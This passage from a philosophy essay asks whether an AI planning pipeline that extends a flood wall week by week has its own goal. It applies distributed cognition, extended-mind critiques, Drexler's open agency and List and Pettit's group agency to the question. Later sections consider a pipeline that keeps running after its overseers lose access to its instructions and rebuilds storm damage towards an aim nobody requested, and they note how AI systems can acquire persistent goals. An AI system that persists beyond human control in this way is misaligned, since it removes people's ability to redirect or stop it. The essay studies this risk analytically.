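The dial also has a fifth bug, which is orange and built into the instrument. Pilots call it the salmon bug. It shows the speed commanded to the flight director, which guides the pilots' flying, or to the autothrottle, which controls engine power. In Hutchins's drawing, the plane is flying at 245 knots and the orange bug is about two knots from that speed.

If the needle is at 245 and a black bug is at 227, nothing is wrong, because the plane hasn't slowed down that far yet. If the needle and the orange bug disagree, the plane's speed is supposed to change until they match. The black bugs for minimum speeds record facts about the plane at its present weight. The orange bug shows a target, and a machine may be acting on it without either pilot thinking of the number. (The bug at 128 does a bit of both, since the pilots will eventually aim for that speed.) The orange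 bug therefore differs from Otto's notebook, which held only facts, because it displays an aim.

It is harder to say whose aim the target speed is. The autothrottle holds that speed the way a thermostat holds a temperature, and would do the same for a speed that made no sense. The pilots may have chosen the speed because air traffic control asked for it. Their airline's manual and federal regulations set most of the procedure. If the controller asks for a lower speed, the pilots change the setting, and nothing in the cockpit acts to restore the old one.

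A defender could say that the target speed belongs to the cockpit as a whole, because the whole system keeps it correct. Before landing, both pilots check their speed bugs against each other's dials and against the card, so they will probably catch a wrong speed. But they check it against what a safe landing requires, and both pilots want a safe landing. As long as the pilots' goal matches the one attributed to the cockpit, the case can't show that the cockpit has a goal of its own.

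Hutchins attributes memory to the cockpit but doesn't discuss its aims. He takes the task of matching the wing to the plane's speed as given and explains how the system does it. With his method, an analyst has to specify a task before identifying which things function together. This is harmless for an airliner, since everyone agrees on what the crew is doing, but for the flood wall it assumes an answer to the disputed question. An analyst who starts with the task of finishing the wall will find a system of people, machines and concrete that does it. Another analyst who starts with the task of choosing the best works each week could find the same system doing that.

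One approach is to follow the information through the weekly cycle and look for something like the orange bug. The surveyor measures the length of the concrete, and the pipeline uses that length to produce a proposal, a score and finally orders for the crew. The planner subtracts 480 metres from 1,200, but only to work out what the rest would cost. If a rival project scores higher, the crew goes elsewhere and the gap stays open. Nothing in the cycle treats the missing 720 metres as an error to correct.

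A written order to close the gap, with code that checks the wall against the order every week, would be much more like the orange bug. The city's target would then be recorded in an artifact, and people could ask who set it.

The orange bug has another feature that might help a defender of the bare wall. Its base is about ten knots wide, so a pilot can tell that the plane is within five knots of the target when the needle points at any part of the bug. Pilots found this use themselves, and nobody had planned it. An engineer who wrote the specifications for a similar instrument told Hutchins that they didn't state the width. The engineers drew the base wide enough to find easily and narrow enough not to hide more than one large mark on the scale.

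An old railway embankment on the line of the flood wall could likewise become part of the city's system without anyone intending it. This gives the distributed view an advantage over the extended-mind thesis, which had trouble with a purpose that nobody had endorsed. But the pilots already wanted to stay within five knots, and the bug happened to help them. The embankment, too, might happen to serve something the city already wanted, so neither example shows a goal coming about by accident.

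### The ship that lost an instrument

*Organizing Work by Adaptation* (Hutchins, 1991) describes a stronger case of something that belonged to a group before it belonged to any member. As a large ship was entering harbour, an engineering breakdown disabled an important piece of navigational equipment, and the team could no longer work in its usual way. The team searched rather chaotically for different ways to do the calculations and divide them up, then settled into a stable new arrangement.

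In hindsight, the arrangement was what one would hope for from a good designer. The participants consciously worked out some of it, but not the new division of mental work, which emerged as each person adapted to what seemed to be the task at hand. Hutchins concludes that the organisation discovered the solution before any of the participants did, although they may have understood and learned it afterwards.

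The ship's team had a division of labour that was in nobody's head. This undermines one quick argument against the distributed view, that a group cannot have anything that isn't already in some member's head. Someone who denies that the city's system has the goal of finishing the wall therefore needs a reason specific to goals.

People who keep getting in each other's way often settle into a stable pattern, but the pattern is a solution only if it solves a problem. The team on the ship came upon its new arrangement without planning it, but everyone already knew the goal, which was to get positions good enough to bring the ship in safely. If the arrangement had kept producing bad positions, they would presumably have gone on changing it.

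The flood wall reverses the harbour case. The flood wall planner deliberately chooses each week's work, but the larger end that the work adds up to is unplanned. The harbour case shows that an organisation can find a solution that no member thought of. Extending this to goals would require a case in which no member had the end in mind either.

### What a crew has that the planners lack

Hutchins's crews could also draw on their memories. Seifert and Hutchins recorded navigation teams at work on several ships and found surprisingly high rates of error. But the teams detected and corrected nearly all the errors before they affected the final result.

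Part of the reason is that sailors start by taking bearings and later move on to jobs that use the bearings, such as plotting. A plotter who sees a strange number has usually done the job that produced it, and can guess what went wrong. Team members also watch and overhear one another. Some ships have an evaluator as well, a qualified navigator who does none of the calculations and checks how well the results fit the physical world.

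One of their examples shows how much this depends on knowing what the work is for. A ship was directly west of its harbour at noon, and someone asked a novice how much farther west it could go and still be back by four o'clock. The novice marked the point four hours' sailing from the harbour. A more experienced sailor who was watching saw at once that a ship going that far would not be back in time.

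Suppose the ship was one hour out. It then had three hours to spare, so it could sail west for another hour and a half and take two and a half hours to return. The novice's answer would have brought it back at seven. The onlooker caught this mistake, which could have happened even with correct measurements, by remembering that the ship had to be home by four.

The pipeline also has an evaluator, which could catch an error like this within a single Monday. Over several weeks, though, the pipeline is less like a crew, because a sailor who made a mistake could learn from the correction, and so could everyone who overheard it. If the planner puts part of the wall where it blocks a drain and the evaluator misses it, next Monday's planner may do the same unless someone has put a warning in the survey.

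Seifert and Hutchins found that crew members caught different errors partly because they looked at the same information in different ways. When the same model is both planner and evaluator, the pipeline may seem to have more shared knowledge than a crew, but two copies of one model, given the same survey, are more likely to miss the same drain. In *Robust Embodied Navigation*, Hutchins also hypothesizes that crews adapt well partly because of how they use their bodies as they work, which a model that only exchanges text cannot do.

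The crew also has a common aim. Keller and Bazerman note that everyone's welfare depends on each person doing the assigned job, whatever their mood. They add that military discipline doesn't fully explain why people do it, because crews on merchant ships and yachts navigate in much the same way. Hutchins writes of sailors who "consent to have their behavior constrained" by others, and calls the people the glue that holds the hardware together. Latour complains that such metaphors are weak and spongy, and wants a more exact account of the different kinds of coordination. Without one, it is hard to tell whether a weekly question and a half-built flood wall could do what the people do on the ship. The planners are asked the same question and will probably give the same answer, but they haven't agreed with one another to finish the wall.

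Finally, a working crew has to keep itself going by training newcomers on the job, since experienced members are always leaving. The pipeline does nothing like this, and it runs again next Monday because the city starts it again.

These differences count mainly against attributing the goal to the pipeline alone. The city's engineers have memories, its officials can learn from a blocked drain, and its residents can complain about one. If these people know about the wall and want it finished, the wider system has the goal in much the same way as a ship's crew has the goal of reaching harbour. But then the goal is also in people's heads, and the wall and the pipeline help them achieve it. If the officials merely approve whatever ranks highest each week, the system still includes people with memories, but nobody has the goal that spans the weeks. The comparison with a crew then gives no reason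 to attribute that goal to the system, although theories of corporate and group agency might supply one.

The wider system also has no obvious boundary. Latour argues that even Hutchins draws the boundary too narrowly, because the landmarks on the shore are also the work of the engineers and cartographers who made the charts. By the same reasoning, the city's system might include the cement supplier and the taxpayers, who all contribute to the wall, though many may not know it exists. A sensible boundary would depend on what one wanted to explain, as it does in Hutchins's own studies, so different investigators could attribute the goal to different systems without any of them being wrong.

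### Hutchins in the engineering of AI agents

Engineers have begun to describe AI agents in Hutchins's terms. In a 2026 review of the memory stores, instructions and control software around language models, Zhou and colleagues apply distributed cognition to the harness. They write that an agent's intelligence is spread across the model's weights, its external memory, its tools, the systems that monitor it and the rules that limit what it can do. They call the harness a cognitive environment because it coordinates all of these. In their view, agency "emerges from the coupling of the model with the environment" rather than from the model alone.

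Much of their argument closely follows the cockpit study. In their example, a shopping list replaces the task of recalling what to buy with the easier task of recognising it on a page, without enlarging anyone's memory. A memory store does the same for a model. They propose to measure how much of an agent's ability comes from the harness by keeping the harness fixed and changing the model inside it. If the new model does as well as the old one, much of the ability was probably outside the weights.

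None of this is a claim that the harness has goals. Zhou and colleagues mention the agent's goals in passing, as something the harness should take into account when selecting what to put in the context window. They want to explain why some agents are more reliable than others, and they can do that without saying whose goals these are.

The review's list of where an agent's intelligence resides also leaves out people, who were part of every system Hutchins studied. People appear elsewhere in the review, mostly as overseers who approve or reject the agent's proposals. This makes it risky to apply Hutchins's findings to AI agents. A ship's crew corrects its errors because its members remember, know each other's jobs and care about the outcome. A harness with the same flow of information might have none of these features unless engineers built substitutes.

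The review does discuss goals in its forecasts. Most current agents plan inside the context window and lose their plans when it is cleared. Zhou and colleagues expect plans to persist in the harness, where agents and people could inspect, revise and share them. Some early agents already kept a list of tasks outside the model. In the city's case, a stored plan would replace the unwritten purpose of the wall. Officials could read it to see what the pipeline was working towards, and could change it, much as a pilot resets the orange bug.

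## The view that the world state is an aid and not part of a mind

The extended mind and distributed cognition views would both count the half-built wall as part of something that thinks or remembers. Critics agree that the planner depends on the survey and that the wall affects what the planner proposes each week, but they deny that this makes the wall part of a mind. Adams and Aizawa (2001), in *The bounds of cognition*, give the example of someone cutting branches with lopping shears. We can treat the person and the shears as one system, but the muscular processes still stop at the arms.

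### Causal coupling

In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, Adams and Aizawa use the name "coupling-constitution fallacy" for the mistake of arguing that a thing is part of a thinker because it is closely causally connected to the thinker. They open with a joke in which a pencil thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 because it is coupled to a mathematician. A thermostat shows why the argument fails. It contains a strip of two metals that expands as the room warms. The strip controls the heater and the heater warms the strip, but the expansion that works the switch happens in the strip, not throughout the heating system. Adams and Aizawa make the same point about kidneys, which can filter blood only if the heart pumps it, although the heart does no filtering.

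The pipeline and the wall also affect each other every week, but if mutual influence were enough to make the wall part of the pipeline's mind, the river would be part of it too. The flood risk makes the wall worth building, and the finished wall will change where the water goes.

In *Coupling, Constitution, and the Cognitive Kind*, Clark replies that a single neuron in a monkey's visual system doesn't think either. Coupling is supposed to make something part of a system that thinks, not to make the part think by itself, and only coupling that meets conditions such as ready access and trust does this. This answers the pencil joke, but it also means that a defender has to show that the wall and the planner interact in the right way, not just closely, and it was already doubtful that the wall meets Clark's conditions.

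Adams and Aizawa don't think the skull matters in itself. Some spiders begin digesting their prey outside their own bodies by injecting enzymes into it. They say thinking could also have extended outside the body, but the evidence suggests that it doesn't in human tool use.

### A parity principle for the other side

Defenders of the extended mind use the parity principle to pick out which outside processes count as cognitive. *There is no Argument that the Mind Extends* reverses the principle: if something in the head works like a process we wouldn't call cognitive outside it, then it isn't cognitive in the head either. Nobody would ordinarily call an address on a page a belief. By the reversed principle, the address stored in Inga's brain isn't a belief until she recalls it, which is close to Gertler's view.

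Both principles can sound fair, because the original corrects a prejudice against things outside the head and the mirrored one corrects a prejudice in favour of things inside it. The original seemed to support the defender when we imagined the planner keeping the wall's length in an internal memory. But we could instead start with the concrete on the riverbank, which nobody takes for a thought, and then imagine the same record inside the model. The mirrored principle implies that the internal record isn't part of the planner's thinking either.

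*There is no Argument that the Mind Extends* concludes that Clark and Chalmers beg the question, because only someone who already thinks the mind might extend has a reason to prefer their version of the parity principle. This doesn't show that the wall is outside the mind. Most critics can't use the mirrored principle either, since they want to count Inga's stored beliefs as part of a mind but not Otto's notebook. Adams and Aizawa accept the original principle, but take it to mean only that being inside the skull can't be what makes a process cognitive. Rupert (2010), in *Extended cognition and the priority of cognitive systems*, also concludes that parity can't by itself separate what is cognitive from what isn't, which leaves both sides needing some other account of the difference.

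### Meaning that people supply

Adams and Aizawa propose that cognition has to involve non-derived content, which is meaning that a state has without anyone assigning it. A thought about a cat has this kind of content, since no one had to agree that it would be about a cat. A white flag doesn't, because it means surrender by agreement. The words in Otto's notebook also get their meaning from agreement, so on this view they are not beliefs.

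The city's written order and its orange stakes also have derived meaning, but the bare wall lacks even that. Adams and Aizawa say the shapes on a Tetris screen don't represent blocks to be fitted together, because "they are the blocks to be fit together". Likewise, the 480 metres of concrete are the wall itself rather than a representation of one.

A defender might look for another kind of meaning in the concrete. Adams and Aizawa cite Fred Dretske's theory that something represents a fact if its function within a system is to indicate that fact. The wall's length indicates how much work remains, but the wall's function is to keep water out. The figure in the survey does have the function of indicating progress, but people gave it that function.

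Clark doubts that there is a clear distinction between derived and non-derived content. Clark also argues that even if there is one, thinking can involve conventional symbols. For example, someone might solve a problem by picturing two overlapping circles, where the overlap stands for the members that two sets share. Adams and Aizawa reply that convention fixes the meaning of circles on paper, but the mental picture could get its meaning in some other way. Similarly, people have mental pictures of cars only because someone invented cars, but that doesn't mean the invention gives the pictures their meaning.

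Clark's example of the Martians is harder to answer. *Memento's Revenge* describes Martians who store images of printed words in their brains and read them later. Most people would count the images as part of a Martian's memory, even though the words have only conventional meaning. On Clark's view, it is enough that the stored words are ready to guide thoughts that have meaning of their own. If that is right, a written order could be part of a mind, provided the planner has such thoughts. Clark's reply gives less support for counting the wall as part of a mind, because the wall has no symbols to read.

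It isn't clear that the planner has thoughts with non-derived content. Adams and Aizawa say that even a future computer running the program of the human mind would lack cognition unless its states had such content. A language model learns from text that people wrote, and the words in its prompts and answers have conventional meanings. If its internal states also get their meaning from people, then the written order's derived meaning is no reason to put the mind's boundary between the model and the order. But this wouldn't help a defender of the extended mind, because there would be no mind for the order to extend.

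The model's internal states may not be derived in the relevant sense. Adams and Aizawa argue that people can't give neurons a meaning by agreement, because nobody can pick out the right neurons. Engineers can pick out the numbers inside a neural network, but they mostly didn't decide what those numbers would stand for. Training produced the patterns, and researchers have to investigate what they represent, if anything. The model's dependence on human text could then be historical, like the dependence of mental pictures of cars on the invention of cars. If so, the model would differ from the written order. The bare wall fails this requirement whether or not the model's states are derived.

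Adams and Aizawa also require the right kind of causal process. Human memory has its own regularities, and they doubt that any science could cover it together with photo albums, address books and string tied round a finger. Clark answers that processes inside the brain may differ from one another just as much, and that people can study home audio systems without finding one law for all the parts. For a language model, the requirement separates one kind of carrier from another rather than the inside from the outside. Once the harness puts a written order in the prompt, the model processes it in much the same way as any other text in the prompt, including its own earlier reasoning, whereas the setting of concrete involves no similar process.

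### Explaining the same behaviour with a smaller mind

Even without a settled account of meaning, a critic can ask what the extended mind hypothesis explains that a simpler view doesn't. *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition* (Rupert, 2004) compares it with embedded cognition, the view that thinking depends heavily on the surroundings but takes place in the organism. Suppose you want to speak to a friend who is the only other person or animal in the room. You don't need a detailed mental picture of the room, because you can look for the only thing that moves. The room makes the task easier without becoming part of your mind.

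Rupert warns against inferring that something is part of an event because we need it to understand the event. A historian can't fully understand Germany's invasion of Poland without knowing about the German economy in the 1920s, but that economy wasn't part of the invasion. Similarly, we can't understand why the planner proposes another 40 metres without knowing about the 480 already built, but this doesn't show that those 480 metres are part of the planner's mind.

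On an embedded account, the weekly survey and the falling cost of the remaining work explain why each planner proposes extending the flood wall and why the pipeline would abandon it for a better scheme. Adding that the wall is part of the pipeline's mind predicts nothing further. In *What Is a Cognitive System?*, Rupert (2019) argues that an extended account has to include everything in the embedded one (a thinker, outside materials and their interaction) and add the claim that the whole collection is a further cognitive system. This larger system is unnecessary if the smaller one already explains the behaviour.

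Clark and Chalmers think their account is simpler because the Otto 2-step adds a needless belief. That may be true for Otto, but the planner takes in the survey, calculates and compares, and the evaluator then scores the result, so the pipeline actually performs the extra steps in the embedded account.

It may still be convenient to say that the pipeline wants to finish the wall. Adams and Aizawa note that people also say a car doesn't want to start or a plant is thirsty. Such remarks can be useful without being good science. An advantage of the embedded account is that it lets us predict when the convenient description will fail, for example when a project worth more per week appears.

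Rupert also raises a dilemma about the conditions for extended belief. If ready access, regular use and trust were enough, anyone who could ring directory enquiries would already believe the right number for every person listed. Clark and Chalmers can avoid this by insisting that the person must also have consciously endorsed the information in the past. But conscious endorsement happens inside the person, so internal processes regain their special status and the notebook starts to look like a tool. In the pipeline, the evaluator's approval would have to distinguish the wall from everything else in the survey. The wall would then be something the evaluator assesses, as the embedded account describes it.

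### What would count as the pipeline's lasting core

Rupert (2009), in *Cognitive Systems and the Extended Mind*, holds that cognitive states are states of a lasting, integrated set of mechanisms. Psychologists find stable patterns when they test the same person with many different materials, and on his view the best explanation is a lasting set of mechanisms inside the person. People test language models similarly, by giving the same weights many different prompts, so there is some reason to look for a lasting core in the pipeline as well.

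Rupert proposes a test for which mechanisms belong to such a core:

1. List the mechanisms that have made a distinctive contribution to a subject's intelligent behaviour, and form every group of two or more.
2. For each kind of behaviour, split each group in two in every possible way, and find the probability that one part contributes given that the other does.
3. Rank these probabilities and look for a natural gap between the high ones and the low ones.
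4. Count how often each mechanism appears above the gap. The mechanisms that appear much more often than the rest make up the cognitive system.

Four mechanisms and one kind of behaviour already give 50 probabilities. The idea behind the test is that people are flexible because the same mechanisms combine in many ways. A special-purpose tool may work well for one task but is not used in the others.

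We first have to decide what counts as a component of the pipeline. This Monday's run of the planner contributes only once. Rupert discusses a similar problem about light, which helps with everything we do by sight but isn't part of the mind. Part of the answer is that no single photon contributes repeatedly. That standard also excludes the separate runs, so the candidates are the things that last from week to week, such as the stored weights, the code and the wall.

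Suppose the pipeline does ten kinds of work for the city, including school repairs and bus timetables. The planner, evaluator and executor work together on all ten, but only the flood work involves the wall. Counting only pairs keeps the numbers small, and each pair gives two probabilities. In the flood work, the planner pairs with the evaluator, the executor and the wall, so it appears six times above the gap, as does the wall. In each of the other nine kinds of work, the planner appears four more times and the wall doesn't appear. The planner, evaluator and executor therefore have a total of 42 appearances each, and the wall has 6.

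The test therefore excludes the wall, but not everything outside the model. A file store that the pipeline used in all ten kinds of work would score as well as the planner. Rupert allows that a phone might pass for the same reason, if its owner used it for enough different things. If the file store belongs to the system, a written order in it could be a state of that system, though not necessarily a goal.

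The core can survive the replacement of a component. As people age, some of the brain's work shifts from the back towards the front. Rupert argues that the test can track such changes, because a mechanism that falls out of use soon scores lower while its former partners keep their scores. A later version of the test also counts what each mechanism would contribute if the occasion arose. If the city changed its planning model in week 15 and kept everything else, the system could survive with a new part. But if the city used different models and code for all three components every week, only the files and the wall would last, and they can't plan on their own. By the test, there would then be no lasting set of cooperating mechanisms to which a goal could belong.

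Rupert agrees with Clark that no central controller is needed, and mentions the robots of the engineer Rodney Brooks, whose control is spread over many parts. But it is still clear where such a robot's lasting machinery ends and the soda cans and walls around it begin.

The test is harder to apply when the pipeline only builds the flood wall. Every component contributes every week, so all four would score six and no gap would appear. Rupert says that without a reasonably wide range of behaviour "all bets are off". Another problem is that the test begins with a subject and then analyses its behaviour. A person's body usually makes it obvious which behaviour to include, but for the pipeline someone has to choose between the flood work, everything the city uses the pipeline for, and everything that copies of the model do anywhere. These choices give different results, so the test can't establish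 by itself that the pipeline is a single agent.

Even if we accept the weights, the code and the standing Monday question as a core, they suggest a lasting goal of proposing useful works in general, rather than finishing this wall.

Clark allows for a mind that grows and shrinks as it takes up outside resources and puts them down. On that view, the wall might belong to the system while Monday's planner is using it. But a person is still there after putting the notebook away, whereas the pipeline's components stop after each cycle. Including the wall in the system for an hour on Monday would therefore not explain how a goal lasts until the next cycle.

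### A site that anyone can change

The philosopher Kim Sterelny objects to the extended mind because notebooks and instruments are in a shared space, where other agents can interfere with them. He argues that people and animals therefore need defences against deception when they use perception, which they don't need in the same way for signals inside the body. Those signals are mostly reliable, in his view, because evolution has produced parts that cooperate and adapt to one another. Clark sets out the objection and answers it in *Memento's Revenge*.

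The riverbank is open to almost anyone. A landowner could move the orange stakes overnight so that the wall protected a private field, and someone with access to the files could alter a written order. The wall is harder to fake, because anyone who adds 40 sound metres along the right line deceives nobody and brings the wall closer to completion. But the landowner could build the first 400 metres of a wall along a line that protected the field. The planner might then propose finishing it for good reasons, and the landowner would have had more influence than the pipeline on what got built.

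Clark replies that people don't guard against deception all the time. Film viewers often miss large changes to a scene while attending to something else. Clark takes this as evidence that the brain treats the scene as a stable store of information it needn't keep checking. The fewer defences against deception someone uses, the more an outside source works like an internal one. Memory isn't perfectly safe either, since psychologists can induce false memories. If Clark is right, a pipeline treats the wall more like a memory when it trusts its survey, and more like something it perceives when it checks for tampering. But it would be odd if the city could make the wall part of the pipeline's mind by cancelling the checks.

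Sterelny also denies that such tools reduce the demands on the brain, and holds that using them takes richer mental abilities. The planner fits this description, since a simpler program could receive the same survey and still not be able to work out what to do next.

The wall isn't adapted to this planner either. Otto wrote his notebook for himself, and Clark says that Otto trusts its contents in a way other readers may not. Any competent planner, even one working for a rival contractor, would accept the survey's account of the wall and, given the same Monday question, would probably also propose finishing it. If the contractor asked instead which works would sell the most concrete, its planner might make the same proposal for a different reason. A planner working for a town downstream might see that the wall would send more water towards the town, and propose a barrier there. All three planners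 would be using the same 480 metres, but each one's goal would depend on the question it had been given.

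## The view that the goal belongs to the people who set the tasks

If each planner's goal depends on the question it is given, the goal may belong to whoever asks the question. This view fits well with the open agency model, a design in which AI systems supply plans, criticism and labour while people supply the aims.

### Goals as prompts

Drexler set out the model in a 2023 post, as an alternative to the usual picture of advanced AI as one powerful agent. Such an agent would have its own goals and might keep its plans secret. An open agency divides the work among separate systems:

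1. People put the goal in a prompt, and a variety of generative models answer it with a variety of plans.
2. Independent critics compare the plans and help to select one.
3. Agents built for particular tasks carry out the plan in small steps, within a schedule and a budget.
4. Independent monitors check the results and guide changes to the plan.

Drexler has in mind long projects such as building a factory or developing a drug. Extremely capable models could in principle fill all of the separate roles, so the view doesn't depend on the planner being too simple to have goals.

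The view depends more on what happens to the plans. A model asked for ten schemes might return a wall, new drains, a bus depot and seven others, and the pipeline discards nine of them. It would be strange to say that the planner wanted all ten. If the evaluator selects the drains, nothing in the planner works against that choice.

The flood wall pipeline differs from this model because nobody supplied the aim of closing the gap as a prompt. The Monday question is about useful works and doesn't mention a wall. The limits on each task also restrict the project less than they seem to. Drexler contrasts them with the open-ended goals that might lead an AI to seek power. Each of the city's orders covers one week and 40 metres, but 30 such orders make a whole wall, so limiting each order doesn't limit the total. To limit the project, the city would have to keep a record of it across the weeks,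 and someone would have to read it.

### Knowledge that lasts without a self

In *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, Drexler (2025) argues that we expect intelligent systems to have goals of their own because every intelligence we knew before AI had evolved. Evolution selects whole organisms, and one that can't stay alive doesn't pass on its genes, so survival underlies everything else an animal can do. In machine learning, training adjusts a model's parameters to do better on tasks, and engineers keep the designs that work. Nothing in this process rewards a system for surviving. Drexler concludes that AI systems have "responsive agency" by default, meaning they apply their intelligence when someone gives them a task or role.

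Long projects still need some continuity. Drexler gives the example of fleet learning, in which many copies of a system share updates based on what all of them have encountered. Every copy benefits, though no lasting individual had all the experience. Knowledge and skill continue without a self that has drives. Drexler kept this argument when he revised the essay in January 2026 as *The Resource Frame*.

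We can describe the half-built wall in the same way. The concrete and the survey record progress, and each new planner uses that record, although no part of the pipeline has had a goal since the previous Monday. But the comparison with a fleet of delivery vans is imperfect. Pooling experience makes the vans better at driving anywhere, without making them more likely to head for one particular town. Another 40 metres of wall makes the pipeline more likely to propose the same wall again, so the site influences which goal the next planner chooses as well as how it pursues it.

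The evolutionary argument also concerns a special kind of goal, the drive to survive. It gives good reason to doubt that the pipeline has a built-in drive to keep itself running, but a system could aim to finish a wall without any concern for its own future. In *The Resource Frame*, Drexler accepts that AI systems do behave in goal-directed ways. The argument in the revised essay requires only that some designs for highly capable AI remain bounded and steerable, and whether the city's pipeline is one of them depends on its details.

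### A borrowed purpose

Drexler doesn't discuss a case like the flood wall, but the post and the essay suggest an argument about it. The planner has no preference between walls and drains until someone asks a question. The evaluator ranks proposals by the city's standard of usefulness, and the site only shows how far the work has got. So only the city wants anything built. The pipeline's purpose is then like a corkscrew's, which is to open bottles because people make and use it for that.

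The city never asked for a wall, but that is only a small problem for this view. If you ask a friend to bring back whatever looks good at the market and she brings pears, the pears serve your purpose even though you hadn't thought of them.

In *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, Nyholm defends a similar view of self-driving cars and military robots. Nyholm grants that these machines have agency of a sort, but holds that they exercise it in collaboration with people who supervise and have authority over them. *Instrumental Robots* sets out Nyholm's definition of supervised agency, in which a system pursues a goal on the basis of representations and within certain rules, while some authority can stop it or take control.

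This definition adds to the corkscrew comparison by distinguishing two reasons a purpose may be borrowed. Someone wanted the result, or someone can call off the work. These are usually the same people, but they needn't be.

### After the officials leave

Suppose the officials who set up the pipeline, hoping it would produce a river wall, have all left. If their successors still send the question each Monday and read the answers, the purpose is largely unchanged, because it belongs to the city as an institution. A school likewise keeps its aims when the head teacher retires.

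It is harder to say whose purpose it is if nobody sends the question. A timer issues it, a standing account pays the crew, and the wall keeps growing though no official has read a proposal for months. A defender of borrowed purpose can compare the pipeline to a hotel alarm clock that the previous guest set for five in the morning. It wakes the next guest, who wanted to sleep, but nobody thinks the clock wants her to get up. It is still following the previous guest's instruction, even though that guest has left.

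The clock can't adjust to setbacks, though. If a storm washes away 80 of the first 480 metres, finishing the wall takes 20 more weeks, which makes it worth 3 million euros for each of those weeks. The drains are worth only 1.8 million a week, so the planner proposes the wall again and the crew rebuilds the missing part. An observer who couldn't see the city's files would see a system that recovers from damage and keeps working towards a goal that nobody is asking for.

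The defender can reply that the pipeline is still answering the old question, and that anyone who edits the text the timer sends can redirect the work by the following Monday. But this reply works only if someone can access the timer. If the last administrator left without handing over the password, no authority can stop the pipeline, and it no longer fits the definition of supervised agency. Its purpose would then be "borrowed" only in the sense of where it came from.

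The origin of a purpose doesn't settle whose it is now. List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, points out that parents play a key part in making people who they are, yet their adult children are separate agents. List thinks that AI systems above a certain level of autonomy are likewise distinct from the people who design, own and operate them. The comparison fits the pipeline badly while officials can rewrite its question every Monday, since parents have no such control over their adult children, but it fits better once nobody can change the question.

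### Designs that hold on to a goal

Drexler accepts that AI systems can come to show goal-directed or self-preserving behaviour. A note in both the 2025 essay and its revised version lists several causes, including reinforcement learning, imitation of the human behaviour in training data, and "architectural choices creating persistent goal-maintenance". Drexler calls the result "contingent agency" because it comes from particular conditions and design choices rather than from intelligence itself, and therefore thinks that changes in training, design and governance can address it.

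The note doesn't specify which designs maintain a goal. A written order that the software enforces surely would, but it is less clear whether the bare wall would. Nobody built the first 40 metres to preserve an aim, but the city did choose to show every planner the site and to rank works by value per remaining week. Together these choices favour a half-finished wall over a new project, though only while the wall is still worth finishing.

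One objection to the 2023 post is that a system with many parts can have goals that are very hard to change, even if no part protects them. Corporations, totalitarian regimes and ant colonies are the usual examples. If the objection is right, knowing that each planner takes its goal from a prompt does little to help us predict how easily the whole system's goals can be changed.

The objection is a good reason to examine particular designs, but its examples resist change for different reasons. A regime usually has many members who would lose their positions if it changed, so some of them guard its goals. Evolution has shaped ants' separate habits so that they keep the colony going, although no ant guards the colony's aims. The wall is hard to displace because of its price. After 28 weeks, only two weeks of work remain, and a rival scheme would have to promise more than 30 million euros a week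 to beat it. The city could still cancel the wall easily if it had access to the Monday question, because no planner has a stake in the wall and changing one sentence would be enough.

Ismael's *Self-organization and Self-governance* contrasts systems that direct their parts toward goals they have formulated with systems whose parts each act on their own. Insect colonies are of the second kind, but they can still look goal-directed. The pipeline is a mixture of the two. Each Monday it brings information together and makes a decision, but it makes no decision that covers the whole series of Mondays.

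### What a group needs before it has its own goals

List and the philosopher Philip Pettit have developed an account of when a collective is an agent in its own right. List defines an agent as something that has beliefs, has desires or goals, and can act on both. A group may have these in a functional sense, without feelings. Firms and states are plausible examples, because social scientists can't easily explain what they do without treating them as agents. Pedestrians who happen to be on the same street are not a group agent, and workers don't become one just by going on strike together.

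A group agent's attitudes can differ from those of its members. For example, a council of three might agree to build a wall if and only if the flood risk is serious, the wall would hold and the city can afford it.

| | Is the risk serious? | Would the wall hold? | Can the city afford it? | Build the wall? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Ben | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Cleo | Yes | No | Yes | No |
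| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

If the council adopts the majority view on every question, it contradicts itself. *Five elements of group agency* (Pettit, 2023) discusses a simpler case of this problem, known as the discursive dilemma. In one remedy, the members compare each vote with the earlier ones, and if the votes are inconsistent, they decide together which to give up. If this council keeps its three reasons, it will adopt the goal of building a wall even though every member voted against building it.

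In Hutchins's harbour case, a group found a solution that no member had thought of. The council goes further by adopting a goal that no member had favoured. The city is also a more durable owner of the borrowed goal than any official, because it could keep the goal after Ana, Ben and Cleo had all left.

The pipeline itself meets List's conditions to some extent. The survey gives it something like beliefs, the Monday question and the evaluator's standard give it something like a desire, and the executor acts on both. Pettit adds that an agent must be able to pursue its goals flexibly in different circumstances. Strangers on a beach who form a human chain to save a drowning child act together, but nothing about them as a group determines what they would have done about a child on a crumbling cliff. They lack a "plan, as it were, for making plans", which the pipeline has because its weekly routine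 produces a proposal for almost any state of the city. The pipeline could also survive a change of model, much as a firm survives a change of staff.

However, this flexibility serves useful works in general. If the remaining ground proved so soft that the crew could build only 10 metres of wall a week, a group that wanted the gap closed would look for another way to close it. The pipeline would calculate that the last 720 metres would take 72 weeks, reducing the wall's value to about 0.8 million euros a week, and would propose the drains instead.

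Pettit also requires the members of a human group to go along knowingly with what the group asks of them, and to authorise a voice that speaks for it. The voice could be a spokesperson or a decision procedure, and when it announces that the group intends something, the group thereby intends it. This lets a group make commitments. The council could promise the town downstream to finish the wall by October, and the town could hold it to that. No component of the pipeline could make such a promise on behalf of next Monday's planner, which would have no record of it unless someone had put it in the survey.

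These requirements don't apply to ants. Pettit calls an ant colony an organic agent, which acts for discernible goals that its members never agreed to. So the planners' lack of agreement doesn't rule out a shared goal of this kind. But an ant colony keeps itself going when its nest sites, food and enemies change, whereas the pipeline gives up the wall when the ground is too soft.

### A goal outside every planner

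An agent needs a goal, awareness of its situation, the ability to plan and the ability to act. These can come from different places, so it may be a mistake to look for the component that has the goal. A driver chooses a destination and a navigation app plans the route. A doctor treating a patient in a coma observes, plans and acts, while the patient's wishes provide the goal. A company may exist to make money for its shareholders, and its directors can work out how to do that even if they don't personally care about it.

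In the flood wall case, the survey and the model's general knowledge provide the awareness, the planner makes the plans, and the executor has the crew carry them out. The Monday question provides the goal. A planner could be very capable and still have no goal except the one in the question, which supports the idea of borrowed purpose.

But a goal missing from every planner need not belong to the users. The company's purpose may be written in its founding documents, and it remains the company's purpose even in a year when no director or shareholder thinks about it. Similarly, if the Monday question is in a file that the timer reads but nobody has opened for years, the file seems more like part of the machinery than a request from anyone. An engineer who counts the file as part of the system can reasonably say that the system has a goal, though that goal would be useful works in general rather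 than the wall.

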